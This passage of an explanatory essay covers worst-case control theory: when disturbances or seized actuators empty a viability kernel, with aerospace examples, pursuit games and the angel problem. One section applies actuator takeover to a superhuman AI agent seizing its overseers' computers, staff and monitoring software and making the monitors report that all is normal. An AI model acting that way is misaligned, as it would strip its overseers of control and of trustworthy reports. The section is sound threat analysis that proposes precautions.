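| 1 | empty | 0 (a single state) |
| above 1 | empty | empty |

With $a = 0.5$ and the other numbers unchanged, the state drifts back towards 0 by itself. If the controller moves first and $\bar w$ is at most 1, the formula gives $r_1 = 1$, so the procedure deletes nothing and the kernel is all of K. For any $\bar w$ above 1, the condition $r_0 \ge \bar w$ fails and the first round deletes everything. A controller that sees $w$ first can hold all of K up to $\bar w = 1.5$. At that strength, the worst push takes the state from 1 to $0.5 + 1.5 = 2$, and the controller brings it back to 1. Above 1.5, the kernel is again empty.

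### Why the kernel can vanish all at once

In three of these four cases, the kernel is still a wide interval at the critical disturbance size and is empty just above it. The kernel shrinks to a point only when $a = 2$ and the controller sees the opponent's move.

When the controller moves first and the disturbance is added to the state, a nonempty kernel cannot shrink to a point while the disturbance set W keeps its size. From any state in the kernel, the controller must have a move after which every possible disturbance leaves the state in the kernel. The kernel must therefore contain a complete copy of W, shifted to wherever the controller aimed, so it is at least as large as W. With $a = 2$ and $\bar w = 0.5$, the kernel runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and is exactly one copy of W.

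The size of the kernel can thus be a poor guide to how close it is to disappearing, and with $a = 0.5$ it gives no warning at all. The controller also has little time when the opponent's largest move is only slightly above the critical size. With $a = 2$, an opponent whose largest move is 0.501, which is 0.2% above the critical size, can force an exit from every state in K within nine steps.

### What the critical size depends on

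The same rule gives the critical size for any positive $a$ when the controller moves first:

$$w^* = \begin{cases} \min\left(L,\ \bar u / a\right) & \text{if } a \ge 1,\\ \min\left(L,\ (1-a)L + \bar u\right) & \text{if } a < 1.\end{cases}$$

The limit $L$ appears in both lines because K must contain a copy of W. The other term in the first line comes from the width at which the deletions settle. For $a > 1$ and a large enough K, this width is $(\bar u - \bar w)/(a - 1)$, which is at least $\bar w$ exactly when $\bar w \le \bar u/a$. The other term in the second line is the largest push that the controller can withstand at the edge of K, where the natural drift towards 0 helps it by $(1-a)L$. If the push is larger, the first round deletes a strip at the edge. The drift is weaker at the new edge, so later rounds delete increasingly wide strips until nothing is left.

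When $a$ is above 1, widening K beyond $\bar u/a$ does not raise the critical disturbance size. With $a = 2$ and $\bar u = 1$, the critical size is 0.5 whether $L$ is 1 or 1,000. A state at 500 doubles to 1,000 in one step, and the controller can subtract only 1. Beyond that width, counting more states as acceptable therefore cannot make an empty kernel nonempty.

When $a$ is below 1, a wider K can raise the disturbance size that empties the kernel. In the heated room, the kernel is empty once the opponent's open window cools the room by more than 0.7 degrees an hour. If people also accept temperatures down to 16 °C, this threshold rises to 0.9 degrees an hour, because a cooler room loses less heat to the outside.

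### From one dimension to many

Trodden and colleagues study systems whose state has any number of components:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k.$$

The matrix $A$ replaces $a$, and $B$ turns the controller's moves into changes of state. The sets K, U and W are convex, closed and bounded, with 0 in their interiors. Trodden and colleagues also assume that the system would be controllable if the controller's moves were unlimited, but this does not ensure that any state is safe, as with the aeroplane in the ten-metre cube.

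Trodden and colleagues are motivated partly by computer security. Earlier work by others on attacks had found that small, well-chosen disturbances can make a control scheme break its limits. Trodden and colleagues ask when every possible scheme must fail. Their attacker injects false data into a plant's control signals, and their conditions describe cases in which the operator cannot keep the plant safe even after detecting the attack.

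The disturbance set has a fixed shape and a variable size, $W = \alpha S$, where $S$ is a basic shape, such as a square, and $\alpha$ is a positive scale factor. A larger $W$ never helps the controller, as Saoud and Arcak (2023) state in a lemma for discrete-time systems in general in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*. The critical disturbance size is therefore a single value of $\alpha$.

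For a given $\alpha$, the set $C_k$ of states that can last $k$ steps follows from the recursion

$$C_0 = K, \qquad C_{k+1} = K \cap A^{-1}\big((C_k \ominus \alpha S) \oplus (-BU)\big).$$

The operation $\ominus$ shrinks $C_k$ to the points that stay in $C_k$ under every disturbance, and $\oplus$ then widens the result by every correction the controller can make. Applying $A^{-1}$ gives the states that would move into this widened set without control or disturbance, and the last step discards any that lie outside $K$. In one dimension, the steps are to subtract $\bar w$ from $r$, add $\bar u$, divide by $a$ and cap the result at $L$.

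A computer could run the recursion for many values of $\alpha$ and record where the sets become empty. But Trodden and colleagues point out that this scales badly with the number of components and gives only a number for one particular system. They wanted formulas that show what the threshold depends on.

They get these by looking at the state along special directions. A left eigenvector of $A$ is a direction $\varphi$ along which the matrix only multiplies the state's component by a fixed number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. If $\xi = \varphi^\top x$ is that component, it evolves as

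$$\xi' = \lambda \xi + v + \omega,$$

where $v = \varphi^\top Bu$ and $\omega = \varphi^\top w$ are the components of the two players' moves in the same direction. This is the one-dimensional system again, with $\lambda$ in place of $a$. The limits on $\xi$, $v$ and $\omega$ come from the support function, which measures how far a set extends in a given direction. Write $h_K$, $h_{BU}$ and $h_S$ for the extents of K, of the controller's possible pushes and of the basic disturbance shape along $\varphi$.

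For a positive eigenvalue and sets that are symmetric about 0, the kernel is empty if, for some number of steps $k$,

$$\alpha > \frac{h_K + h_{BU}\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{k-2})}{h_S\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{k-1})}.$$

The numerator adds up what the controller has in its favour, namely the room in K and its own pushes, each multiplied by $\lambda$ for every step that follows it. The denominator does the same for the opponent's pushes. It has one more term because the opponent moves last. As $k$ grows, the bound approaches

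$$\alpha > \frac{h_{BU}}{\lambda\, h_S} \ \text{ if } \lambda \ge 1, \qquad \alpha > \frac{(1-\lambda)h_K + h_{BU}}{h_S} \ \text{ if } \lambda < 1.$$

These limits are the best of the bounds if $\lambda h_K$ is greater than $h_{BU}$. Otherwise the one-step bound, $h_K/h_S$, is at least as good. For the single-number system, the formulas give the exact values, 0.5 when $a = 2$ and 1 when $a = 0.5$.

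A negative eigenvalue makes the state switch sides of 0 at each step. If the sets are symmetric, the same formulas hold with $|\lambda|$ in place of $\lambda$. Otherwise the bound combines the players' strengths in the two directions. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate, so Trodden and colleagues test a direction that rotates with it, and $|\lambda|$ again replaces $\lambda$.

### Unstable directions favour the opponent

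If an eigenvalue is unstable, meaning its magnitude is greater than 1, the limiting formula depends only on how strong the two players are along the eigenvector and how fast deviations grow. The extent of K drops out, just as $L$ did in one dimension.

In an unstable system, an opponent that can match every push of the controller in the opposite direction wins by cancelling them all. The state then runs away as if nobody were controlling it. Trodden and colleagues compare this to jamming attacks, which cut the link between a controller and its machinery. Their formula shows that a weaker opponent can also win. Its pushes only have to exceed $1/\lambda$ times the controller's, because any deviation left uncorrected grows by a factor of $\lambda$ before the controller can act again. With $\lambda = 2$, an opponent slightly more than half as strong as the controller leaves no safe state.

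Finding the best attack is in general an intractable optimisation problem, with one player's choices nested inside the other's. It is easy along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, where the opponent checks the sign of $\xi$ and pushes outwards as hard as it can. Trodden and colleagues show that this greedy attack always drives the state out of K in finite time once $\alpha$ is above the bound. The opponent must know the eigenvector but need not plan ahead, so in this class of systems it wins through strength rather than superior intelligence.

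### Why the formulas can prove only emptiness

If $\xi$ leaves its permitted range, then $x$ has left K, so an opponent that wins along one eigenvector wins the whole game. But the controller has to keep the state safe in every direction with the same move, and a push that helps along one eigenvector may do harm along another. A controller that could win each one-dimensional game separately might therefore lose when it has to play them all at once.

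The algebra has the same limitation. The set $C_k$ is hard to analyse directly, so Trodden and colleagues replace it with a larger set, formed by adding all of the controller's corrections to K and then subtracting all of the disturbances. This order favours the controller, because in the real game a disturbance may already have removed every safe state before the later corrections arrive. If the larger set is empty, $C_k$ must be empty too, but if the larger set contains points, $C_k$ may still be empty.

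Therefore, when $\alpha$ is below the bound, a safe rule may or may not exist. Trodden and colleagues leave to future work the converse problem of how small the disturbances must be to guarantee that a safe rule exists.

### Two worked examples

The first numerical example in Trodden and colleagues has two components and two unstable eigenvalues, 1.2 and −1.5. The first component must stay between −5 and 5, and the second between −2 and 2. The controller can choose any number from −0.5 to 1, and the basic disturbance shape lets the opponent shift each component by up to 1.

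Along the eigenvector for 1.2, the controller can push by 0.441 one way and 0.221 the other, and the basic disturbance shape extends 1.285 each way. The formula uses the larger push and gives $0.441/(1.2 \times 1.285)$, or about 0.29. The eigenvector for −1.5 gives about 0.53. Either condition is enough, so disturbances above 0.29 empty the kernel, although shifts of that size look small compared with the limits of 5 and 2.

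A calculation like the one for a single number shows that the true threshold is lower still. Suppose the surviving values of $\xi$ run from $-c$ to $d$, and let $m = 1.285\alpha$ be the opponent's largest push in that direction. To keep the ends from moving outwards, the controller needs $0.2d \le 0.441 - m$ and $0.2c \le 0.221 - m$. The interval must also be at least as wide as the range of disturbances, so $c + d \ge 2m$. Adding the first two conditions and using the third gives $m \le 0.276$, so no safe state exists when $\alpha$ is above about 0.21. The published bound is looser because it assumes the controller has its stronger push in both directions.

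The other example is a double integrator, the standard model of an object pushed by a force. Its position and speed must both stay between −5 and 5. The controller can push with a force of at most 1, and the opponent can push in the same way with a force of at most $\alpha$. The eigenvalue is 1, so deviations in speed neither grow nor shrink by themselves.

The formula for $k$ steps gives $1 + 4/k$. This test guarantees the opponent an exit in one step if $\alpha$ is above 5, in two steps if it is above 3, and in ten if it is above 1.4. Trodden and colleagues derive a separate bound for such repeated eigenvalues, which in this example accounts for how speed accumulates into position. For the first four steps it gives 10, 5.5, 2.8 and 1.9, so it is weaker than the other bound for three steps and stronger at the fourth. Both bounds approach 1 as $k$ grows.

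When they searched numerically for the exact threshold, they found it was slightly lower than this. The case where the two players are equally strong shows why. Whatever the controller does first, the opponent can choose a push that leaves the object with a speed of at least 1 in one direction or the other. The opponent then cancels every push by the controller, so the position changes by at least 1 per step until the object leaves K. The kernel is therefore already empty at $\alpha = 1$, a case the formula leaves undecided.

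### Proving that a kernel exists

To prove that the kernel is nonempty, we only need to find one rule that works from one state. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, give an exact test for systems of the form $x' = Ax + w$. These systems have no control input, but the test also applies to a controller that follows a rule $u = Fx$ with a fixed matrix $F$, because the system then becomes $x' = (A + BF)x + w$, which has the required form.

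In their setting, the disturbance $w$ and the matrix $A$ may both vary arbitrarily from step to step, with $A$ drawn from a known family. They assume that this family is uniformly exponentially stable, meaning that every product of its matrices shrinks at least as fast as some common exponential rate. A family can fail this condition even if each matrix is stable by itself. Suppose one matrix turns the state $(x, y)$ into $(2y, 0)$ and another turns it into $(0, 2x)$. Applying either matrix twice takes every state to 0, but an opponent that alternates between them turns $(0, 1)$ into $(2, 0)$ and then $(0, 4)$, so the state quadruples every two steps.

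The test uses a set R, which collects the points that the disturbances can bring the state arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times, starting from 0. If the family is uniformly exponentially stable, the disturbances are bounded and K is closed, then

$$\text{the kernel is nonempty} \iff R \subseteq K.$$

The proof uses two facts about R. First, no disturbance can take the state out of R, so if K contains R, all of R belongs to the kernel. Second, R lies inside every nonempty closed set that the state can never leave, because stability makes the effect of the starting point fade, so disturbances can bring the state arbitrarily close to every point of R from anywhere. If K contains any such set, it therefore contains R.

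When the state is a single number, with $a = 0.5$ and no controller, the disturbances can add up to $\bar w(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 2\bar w$ in either direction. So R is the interval from $-2\bar w$ to $2\bar w$, which fits inside the interval from −1 to 1 exactly when $\bar w$ is at most 0.5. A controller with pushes of up to 1 raises this critical size to 1.

R can be hard to compute because it depends on an infinite time horizon. Wang and Axehill therefore add a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose D is a closed convex set containing 0, every matrix in the family maps D into $\lambda D$ for some $\lambda$ below 1, and W fits inside $\nu D$. If D scaled by $\nu/(1 - \lambda)$ fits inside K, the kernel is nonempty. The scale factor is the sum $\nu(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots)$, which bounds the total effect of all the disturbances as each one fades over time.

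Wang and Axehill also study when the deletion procedure stops. In the single-number system with $a = 2$ and $\bar w = 0.25$ it never does, because the half-width after $n$ rounds is $0.75 + 0.25/2^n$, which approaches 0.75 without reaching it. For their systems without a controller, they prove that the procedure stops if K is bounded and contains, with a margin on all sides, a closed set that the state can never leave. They bound the number of rounds in terms of that margin and the rate at which the matrices shrink the state.

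Applying the exact test to a controller with a fixed rule gives lower bounds on the critical disturbance size, whereas the formulas of Trodden and colleagues give upper bounds. If the rule keeps some state safe, the worst-case kernel is nonempty, but if it keeps none safe, a better rule might still do so.

In the single-number system with $a = 2$, the rule $u = -1.5x$ leaves $x' = 0.5x + w$. The controller's limit of 1 allows this rule only for $|x| \le 2/3$, so R fits if $2\bar w \le 2/3$, and the kernel is nonempty up to at least $\bar w = 1/3$. The rule $u = -2x$ cancels the old deviation, leaving $x' = w$, and works for $|x| \le 0.5$, so the kernel is nonempty up to $\bar w = 0.5$. This matches the upper bound, so 0.5 is the exact threshold, and there is no need to run the deletion procedure to find it.

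For the double integrator, the formulas prove that the kernel is empty only when $\alpha > 1$. A rule that removes every deviation within two steps needs pushes up to three times as strong as the opponent's, so it proves that the kernel is nonempty only up to $\alpha = 1/3$. These results leave the range $1/3 < \alpha \le 1$ undecided.

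## An opponent that takes over some of the controls

In the linear systems above, the disturbance set W could grow while the control set U stayed the same. An opponent can also gain strength by seizing the controller's actuators, such as thrusters, rudders or valves. Each actuator it seizes enlarges W and shrinks U.

Something like this happened by accident at the International Space Station in 2021, when a software failure fired the thrusters of the Nauka laboratory module after it docked. The station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes, and other thrusters pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel. A takeover could also be deliberate. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) mentions a network of traffic lights whose timings malicious actors could control because the network lacked authentication software.

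### Hostile inputs at full strength

Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, describe a takeover with the equation

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + Cw.$$

Here $u$ lists the inputs that the controller still commands, and $w$ lists those the opponent has seized. The matrices $B$ and $C$ turn these inputs into motion. The term $Ax$ is the drift, the system's motion when every input is zero. Every input lies between −1 and 1 both before and after the takeover, so a seized actuator keeps its full strength. Most work on faulty equipment deals with milder failures, in which an actuator jams or weakens.

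Bouvier and Ornik assume that every actuator has a sensor, so the controller can read the hostile input $w$ in real time. It can react to past and present values of $w$ but not to future ones. The safe set in this game is therefore the discriminating kernel.

### Hájek's duality theorem

In 1974 the mathematician Otomar Hájek showed how to turn this two-player game into a problem with one player:

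1. Collect all the pushes that the controller can still produce. This is the set $BU$.
2. Collect all the pushes that the opponent can produce. This is the set $CW$.
3. Keep only the net pushes $z$ that the controller can bring about whatever the opponent does:

$$Z = BU \ominus (-CW) = \{z : z - Cw \in BU \ \text{ for every } w \in W\}.$$

4. Replace the game with the system $\dot{x} = Ax + z$, in which the controller picks any $z$ in $Z$ and has no opponent.

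The theorem is that the controller can drive the state to 0 at time $T$ against every hostile input if and only if it can drive the state to 0 at time $T$ in the one-player system. Bouvier and Ornik extend this from 0 to any target state.

Mathematicians call $Z$ a Minkowski difference. The recursion for the critical disturbance size used the same operation on sets of safe states instead of sets of pushes.

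For one half of the proof, suppose the controller has a plan $z(t)$ that works in the one-player system. In the game, it reads $w(t)$ and chooses $u(t)$ so that $Bu(t) = z(t) - Cw(t)$. Such inputs exist by the definition of $Z$. Then $Bu(t) + Cw(t) = z(t)$, so the state follows the planned path.

The other half, that the controller cannot win the game without such a plan, is harder to prove, and the known proof depends on the system being linear. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (Bouvier, Panag and colleagues, 2023) extends the first half, that a successful plan lets the controller reach its target, to a class of nonlinear systems, but leaves the second half open. In those systems, the controller may still be able to reach its target when no such plan exists.

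### Ten actuators on a line

Suppose ten actuators move a point along a line with no drift. Each adds between −1 and 1 to the point's velocity, and K is the interval from $-L$ to $L$. Once the opponent has taken over $k$ actuators, the controller can add up to $10 - k$ to the velocity in either direction, and the opponent can add up to $k$. The set $Z$ is then the interval from $-(10-2k)$ to $10-2k$, which is empty if $k$ is more than 5.

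| Actuators seized | Controller's strength | Opponent's strength | Margin, $10-2k$ | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | all of K |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | all of K |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | all of K |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | −2 | empty |

As long as $k$ is at most 5, the controller can cancel any push from the opponent and hold the point wherever it starts in K. When $k$ is exactly 5, cancelling the opponent's push can take all of the controller's strength, so the controller can keep the point still but cannot be sure of moving it. If the opponent has six actuators, it can push steadily to the right with strength 6. The controller can push back with at most 4, so the point moves right at a speed of at least 2 and leaves K within $L$ units of time, wherever it started.

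Each seized actuator reduces the margin by two, because the controller loses it and the opponent gains it. An opponent that seizes actuators needs only six of the controller's ten to empty the kernel, while one with its own equipment would need a strength of more than 10. An opponent that only destroyed actuators could never empty the kernel, because nothing would be left to push the point out of K.

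Other disturbances reduce the number of actuators that the controller can lose. If a wind that the controller can measure also pushes with a strength of up to 3, the margin must be at least 3, so the controller can lose three actuators instead of five.

*Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020) proves that a system with $n$ state components and no drift needs at least $2n+1$ actuators to be able to reach any target after losing any one of them. The result assumes that each side has a limit on its total effort over time instead of a limit at every moment.

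One of the proofs starts by rescaling the state so that the actuators' combined strength, measured as the sum of the squares of their effects, is 1 in every direction. The $m$ actuators therefore share a total strength of $n$, the dimension of the state, and the strongest has at least $n/m$. The others can overcome it only if it supplies less than half of the combined strength in the direction it pushes. So $n/m$ must be less than ½, which means $m$ must be more than $2n$.

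On a line, the same reasoning gives three actuators for one loss, and Bouvier and Ornik show that two losses require five. They also found a system with 12 state components that survives any two losses with 46 actuators, three fewer than the $4n+1$ that the result on a line might suggest for $n$ dimensions.

### What drift changes

Bouvier and Ornik call a system *resilient* if, after the takeover, the controller can still steer it from any state to any other, and *resiliently stabilizable* if the controller can still steer it from any state to 0, the desired operating point.

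Without drift, a system is resilient exactly when the remaining controls can overcome every hostile push in every direction with something to spare, as Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems*, explain. With drift, the answer also depends on the eigenvalues of $A$, whose real parts give the rates at which deviations grow or shrink by themselves. If $Z$ has some extent in every direction, Bouvier and Ornik show that:

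- the system is resilient if and only if all these rates are zero;
- it is resiliently stabilizable if and only if none of them is positive.

When the rate is positive, a large enough deviation grows faster than any correction can offset. A negative rate helps the controller return to 0 but keeps it from reaching distant targets, as the heater in the earlier example could not bring the room to 30 °C.

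If $Z$ is flat in some directions, two further conditions must hold. The drift must carry the remaining pushes into those directions, just as a force changes position by first changing speed. And $A^\top$ must have no real eigenvector along which the components of the available pushes all have the same sign or are zero.

Bouvier and Ornik apply these conditions to a three-room office where a worker overrides the heating system by opening and closing a door and a window. All the rates are negative, so the system is resiliently stabilizable but not resilient. Cooling the rooms by less than one degree takes 42.5 seconds in normal operation and up to 110.5 seconds, or 2.6 times as long, against the worker. If a worker seizes the central heating and air conditioning instead, cooling can take 4.7 times as long.

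Resilience is a form of controllability, so a system can lack it and still have a nonempty kernel. If $Z$ is nonempty, it contains 0 because the inputs are symmetric. The controller can then cancel every input from the opponent and keep the state at 0 forever, however unstable the drift. In the system $\dot{x} = x + u + w$, with $|u| \le 2$ and $|w| \le 1$, the controller can hold every state from −1 to 1 if K contains them, but it loses from every state further out.

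Bouvier and Ornik prove that $Z$ is empty exactly when the opponent has a push that the controller cannot fully cancel. Near 0, the drift is too weak to cancel the remainder, so the opponent can stop the state from settling there. Without drift, the remainder is the same everywhere, and the opponent can force the state out of any bounded $K$.

A stabilising drift can keep the kernel nonempty even when $Z$ is empty. Take the system $\dot{x} = -x + u + w$, where the controller chooses $|u| \le 1$ and the opponent chooses $|w| \le 2$. The opponent can always push outwards with a net strength of 1, but the drift cancels this push at a distance of 1 from 0. The kernel is therefore all of $K$ when $K = [-1, 1]$, but it is empty when $K = [-0.9, 0.9]$.

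### A fighter jet with a hostile actuator

Bouvier and Ornik examined ADMIRE, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's computer model of a fighter jet, at Mach 0.3 and an altitude of 2,000 metres. The remaining controls can cancel any single hostile actuator except the two for thrust vectoring, which redirect the engine's exhaust. One turns the nose sideways and the other turns it up or down. Each has a larger effect on its own turning motion than all the other actuators combined, so $Z$ is empty if either becomes hostile.

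Even after losing a weaker actuator, the jet is neither resilient nor resiliently stabilizable, because some deviations grow on their own. But the remaining controls can still cancel the hostile input, so in this model the jet can stay in its original steady flight.

The linear equations hold only near that flight condition, so Bouvier and Ornik also calculated what the jet can do over short periods. If an adversary takes over the right outboard elevon, a flap on the rear edge of the wing, the pilot can still change the roll rate by up to 1.2 radians (about 69 degrees) per second in either direction within 0.2 seconds.

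Their 2020 paper includes a model of a jet that shows why some losses are worse than others. Its four actuators are two elevons, a rudder and a pair of canards (small wings near the nose), which count as one. The jet survives only the loss of the canards. They affect pitch with a strength of 1.65, and the two elevons can counter with 1.27 each. The rudder turns the nose sideways with a strength of 0.88, but the elevons can counter with only 0.28 each. If one elevon is hostile, the other can cancel its roll, but doing so doubles the effect on pitch, which is then more than the canards can correct.

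A model jet with twelve actuators, flying at Mach 0.75 and 3,000 metres, survives the loss of any one actuator except the two for thrust vectoring. The stronger of these has an effect of 882 on pitch, while no other actuator has an effect above 13. Bouvier and Ornik found that limiting thrust vectoring to 1.4 per cent of its range lets the jet survive the loss of any single actuator, provided the pilot keeps control of the main engine thrust. With this limit, an undamaged jet takes significantly longer to reach its targets.

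### Late or missing information

Hájek's theorem requires the controller to respond to each hostile input at once. Bouvier and colleagues study a satellite that inspects another satellite and responds only after a delay. The controller can then guarantee only that the state stays within a certain distance of its planned path. That distance grows with the strength of the hostile inputs and the length of the delay.

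In the ten-actuator example, suppose the controller cancels each hostile push after a delay $\tau$. The opponent's most recent pushes are always uncorrected, and they can move the point by up to $k\tau$. If $k\tau$ is greater than $L$, the opponent can force the point out of K before the correction arrives, so the kernel is empty. With $L = 1$ and $\tau = 0.25$, the controller can lose at most four actuators, instead of five, and still keep the point in K.

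A controller that cannot read the hostile inputs at all is in a weaker position. Bouvier and Ornik compared two controllers for the four-actuator jet after the canards became hostile. One reads the canards' movements and can bring the jet's rotation arbitrarily close to zero. The other, a standard robust method that cannot read them, guaranteed only that the state would end within 5.9 of zero, although the state started 1.7 away. This method relies on approximations, so the best possible controller without this information might do better.

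*Finite-time Reachability for Constrained, Partially Uncontrolled Nonlinear Systems* (Padmanabhan and Ornik, 2026) gives a method that needs only the state. It divides the time before a deadline into intervals, each half as long as the last. In each interval, the controller tries to remove the error left from the previous one, and the guaranteed bound on the error at least halves. But the controller has to undo the damage twice as fast as the opponent did it, so it must be more than twice as strong. In the ten-actuator example, the controller can therefore lose three actuators instead of five. The method also guarantees only that the state reaches its target at the deadline, not that it stays there.

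### An agent that acquires its overseers' resources

These results come from aerospace engineering, but a seized resource counts twice wherever it can change sides. The overseers of a superhuman agent might rely on computers, monitoring software, money and staff. If the agent took control of one of these, the overseers would lose its help and also have to overcome its resistance. LeCun's proposed AI assistants, which enlarge U while they work for humans, would count twice against humans if they joined the opponent. If overseers held seven of ten equal resources, three more losses would empty the kernel, as in the ten-actuator example.

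The jet example suggests, as a precaution, keeping each resource weak enough that the others could cancel it. For example, overseers could limit what any one AI system can do, though they would get less work out of it.

The comparison fails in several places. Hájek's theorem applies to known dynamics, where the controller knows what every actuator does and how strong it is. Nobody has equations for the dynamics of a contest between humans and a superhuman agent. The agent might also get more out of a seized computer than its overseers did, in which case W would grow by more than U shrinks. How much more depends on whether anyone can list the agent's possible actions in advance.

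Overseers might also fail to notice a takeover. On the jet, independent sensors report what each actuator is doing, but an agent that controls the monitoring software could make it report that everything is normal. The controller would then be unable to respond to the opponent's current move, an ability on which Hájek's theorem depends.

The theorem also assumes the number of seized actuators is fixed. With five of ten actuators seized, every state in K is safe, but only if the opponent cannot use those five to seize a sixth. Hidden inputs and further seizures can only hurt the controller, so they can shrink or empty a nonempty kernel but cannot make an empty one nonempty. But losses can also be temporary. Nauka's thrusters stopped pushing against the station when the module ran out of fuel, and overseers might be able to cut the power to a seized computer.

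## Pursuit games and board games against a perfect opponent

If an opponent gets better at choosing among its moves but gains no new ones, the worst-case kernel doesn't change. The kernel already requires a control rule that succeeds against every sequence of moves from W, including any that a more intelligent opponent would choose. This holds even if the opponent knows the rule in full, because it must still choose from the same sequences. An opponent that seizes actuators does gain moves, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

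In the four-state game, for example, an opponent that can subtract at most 1 at each step cannot defeat a controller that always adds 1.

Outside the kernel, the opponent's skill matters, because a perfect opponent can win but a weaker one may not find out how. The kernel therefore contains the states from which the controller can guarantee survival against the best possible play. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) likewise describes the central problem of the field as finding strategies whose performance is guaranteed whatever the adversary does. Mathematicians have worked out who wins several games of this kind, and in some the side that looks weaker can hold out forever.

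### The homicidal chauffeur

In 1951, Rufus Isaacs posed a problem about a driver who tries to run over a pedestrian in an endless, empty car park. The car has a fixed speed and cannot turn more tightly than a circle of radius $R$. The pedestrian moves at a fraction $\gamma < 1$ of the car's speed but can change direction instantly. The driver wins by getting within the capture radius $\ell$ of the pedestrian. Each player always knows where the other is and what the other can do.

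In this game, the pedestrian is the controller and the driver is the opponent. The constraint set K contains every position in which the two are more than $\ell$ apart, and the kernel contains the positions from which the pedestrian can stay more than $\ell$ away from the driver forever.

According to Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, the pedestrian can escape for ever from any starting point outside a finite region if

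$$\frac{\ell}{R} < \gamma \arcsin\gamma + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2} - 1,$$

with the angle in radians. If the ratio on the left is larger than the expression on the right, the driver can catch the pedestrian from anywhere and the kernel is empty. Bopardikar, Bullo and Hespanha, in *A cooperative Homicidal Chauffeur game*, give the same formula with the capture radius as the unit of length.

The formula comes from a manoeuvre that Merz compares to a bullfighter's sidestep. Suppose the pedestrian is half as fast as the car, the car's turning radius is 10 metres and the car is heading straight at him. He waits until it is 5 metres away and then runs at right angles to its path. The driver turns towards him as sharply as possible. By the time the car draws level with him, it has turned through 30 degrees and moved 1.34 metres sideways, while he has run 2.62 metres, leaving a gap of 1.28 metres. This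 is the closest the car gets, because both are then moving sideways at the same speed.

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the right side of the formula is $0.262 + 0.866 - 1 = 0.128$, which is the same gap expressed as a fraction of the turning radius. If the capture radius is 1 metre, the pedestrian survives, because the driver has to circle back for each new attempt and the pedestrian can sidestep again.

| Pedestrian's speed as a fraction of the car's | Critical ratio $\ell/R$ | Turning radius above which he can escape, if $\ell$ = 1 metre |
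|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 31.8 metres |
| 0.5 | 0.128 | 7.8 metres |
| 0.75 | 0.297 | 3.4 metres |

The calculation already assumes the best possible steering, so a superhuman driver in the same car would miss the pedestrian too. A better car would change the result, and more cars might also help. Bopardikar and colleagues prove that enough cars driving in formation can confine a slower pedestrian to a bounded area, however wide their turning circles. This does not mean they can catch him, but a single car that he can evade could not even confine him.

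### The angel and the devil

The mathematician John Conway popularised a game between an angel and a devil on an infinite chessboard. In one turn, an angel of power $p$ can fly to any square that a chess king could reach in at most $p$ moves. After each flight, the devil destroys any one square on the board, which the angel can then fly over but never land on. The devil wins if he leaves her with nowhere to land, and she wins if she can keep moving for ever.

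The angel is the controller here. Her situation looks poor because every move by the devil does permanent damage. Conway (1996) points out in *The Angel Problem* that even a foolish move by the devil helps him a little, since a destroyed square can only get in the angel's way.

Conway credits Elwyn Berlekamp with a proof that the devil can catch an angel of power 1 on any board of at least 32 by 33 squares. The kernel is therefore empty, because every other state of the infinite board differs from the starting state only by having more squares destroyed, which cannot help the angel.

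Gács (2007), in *The angel wins*, proved that an angel with enough power can escape, which he says had been conjectured for about thirty years. Three other proofs appeared independently at about the same time. Máthé (2007), in *The Angel of power 2 wins*, and Oddvar Kloster both showed that power 2 is enough. Raising the angel's power from 1 to 2, which adds one king's move per turn, therefore makes an empty kernel nonempty.

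Máthé's proof has two parts. In the first, he replaces the devil with a "Nice Devil", who never destroys a square that the angel has visited or could have flown to on an earlier turn. Máthé shows that if the ordinary devil can trap the angel inside some bounded area, the Nice Devil can too, despite this restriction.

The proof removes detours from the angel's route. Whenever she could have reached a square directly from a much earlier one, the shortened route goes there directly. The Nice Devil destroys the square that the ordinary devil would destroy in reply to the shortened route, if his own rules allow it. If the angel could escape from the Nice Devil, the shortened route would end on the same square and be a legal escape from the ordinary devil, which the ordinary devil's strategy makes impossible.

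In the second part, the angel escapes from the Nice Devil by treating destroyed squares as walls and following them with her left hand. Máthé assumes that everything to the west is already destroyed when the game begins. The angel starts against this wall, facing north, and each turn runs as far as she can without taking her hand off a wall.

For an angel of power 11, simple counting is enough:

1. In $t$ turns she follows at least $11t$ sides of wall, and she follows no side twice unless she has returned to her starting point.
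2. The devil has destroyed at most $t$ squares, which have at most $4t$ sides between them.
3. At least $7t$ of the sides she followed therefore belong to the original wall, along which she can only go north.
4. Each square the devil destroyed has only one side along which she can go south, so she loses at most $t$ of this distance.
5. She is therefore at least $6t$ squares north of her starting point, and the devil can never turn her back.

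For an angel of power 2, the count has to be tighter. A single square has four sides, but Máthé notes that $n$ connected squares have at most $2n+2$ outer sides, because neighbouring squares share sides. The devil therefore adds only about two sides per turn to a long wall. The angel runs past at least two sides per turn and can pass between squares that touch only at a corner, so the devil cannot build a wall fast enough to lead her back to the line where she started.

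The angel's escape depends on the infinite board. On a finite board with no way off, the devil would eventually destroy every square, whatever the angel's power or strategy. Permanent damage at a steady rate does not by itself empty the kernel, but it does if the controller draws on a limited resource.

### Checkers

The viability kernel in checkers, or draughts, is known to contain the starting position. *Checkers Is Solved*, published by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues in *Science* in 2007, reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. So if K is the set of positions in which a given player has not lost, either player can stay in their own K from the first move, whatever the opponent does.

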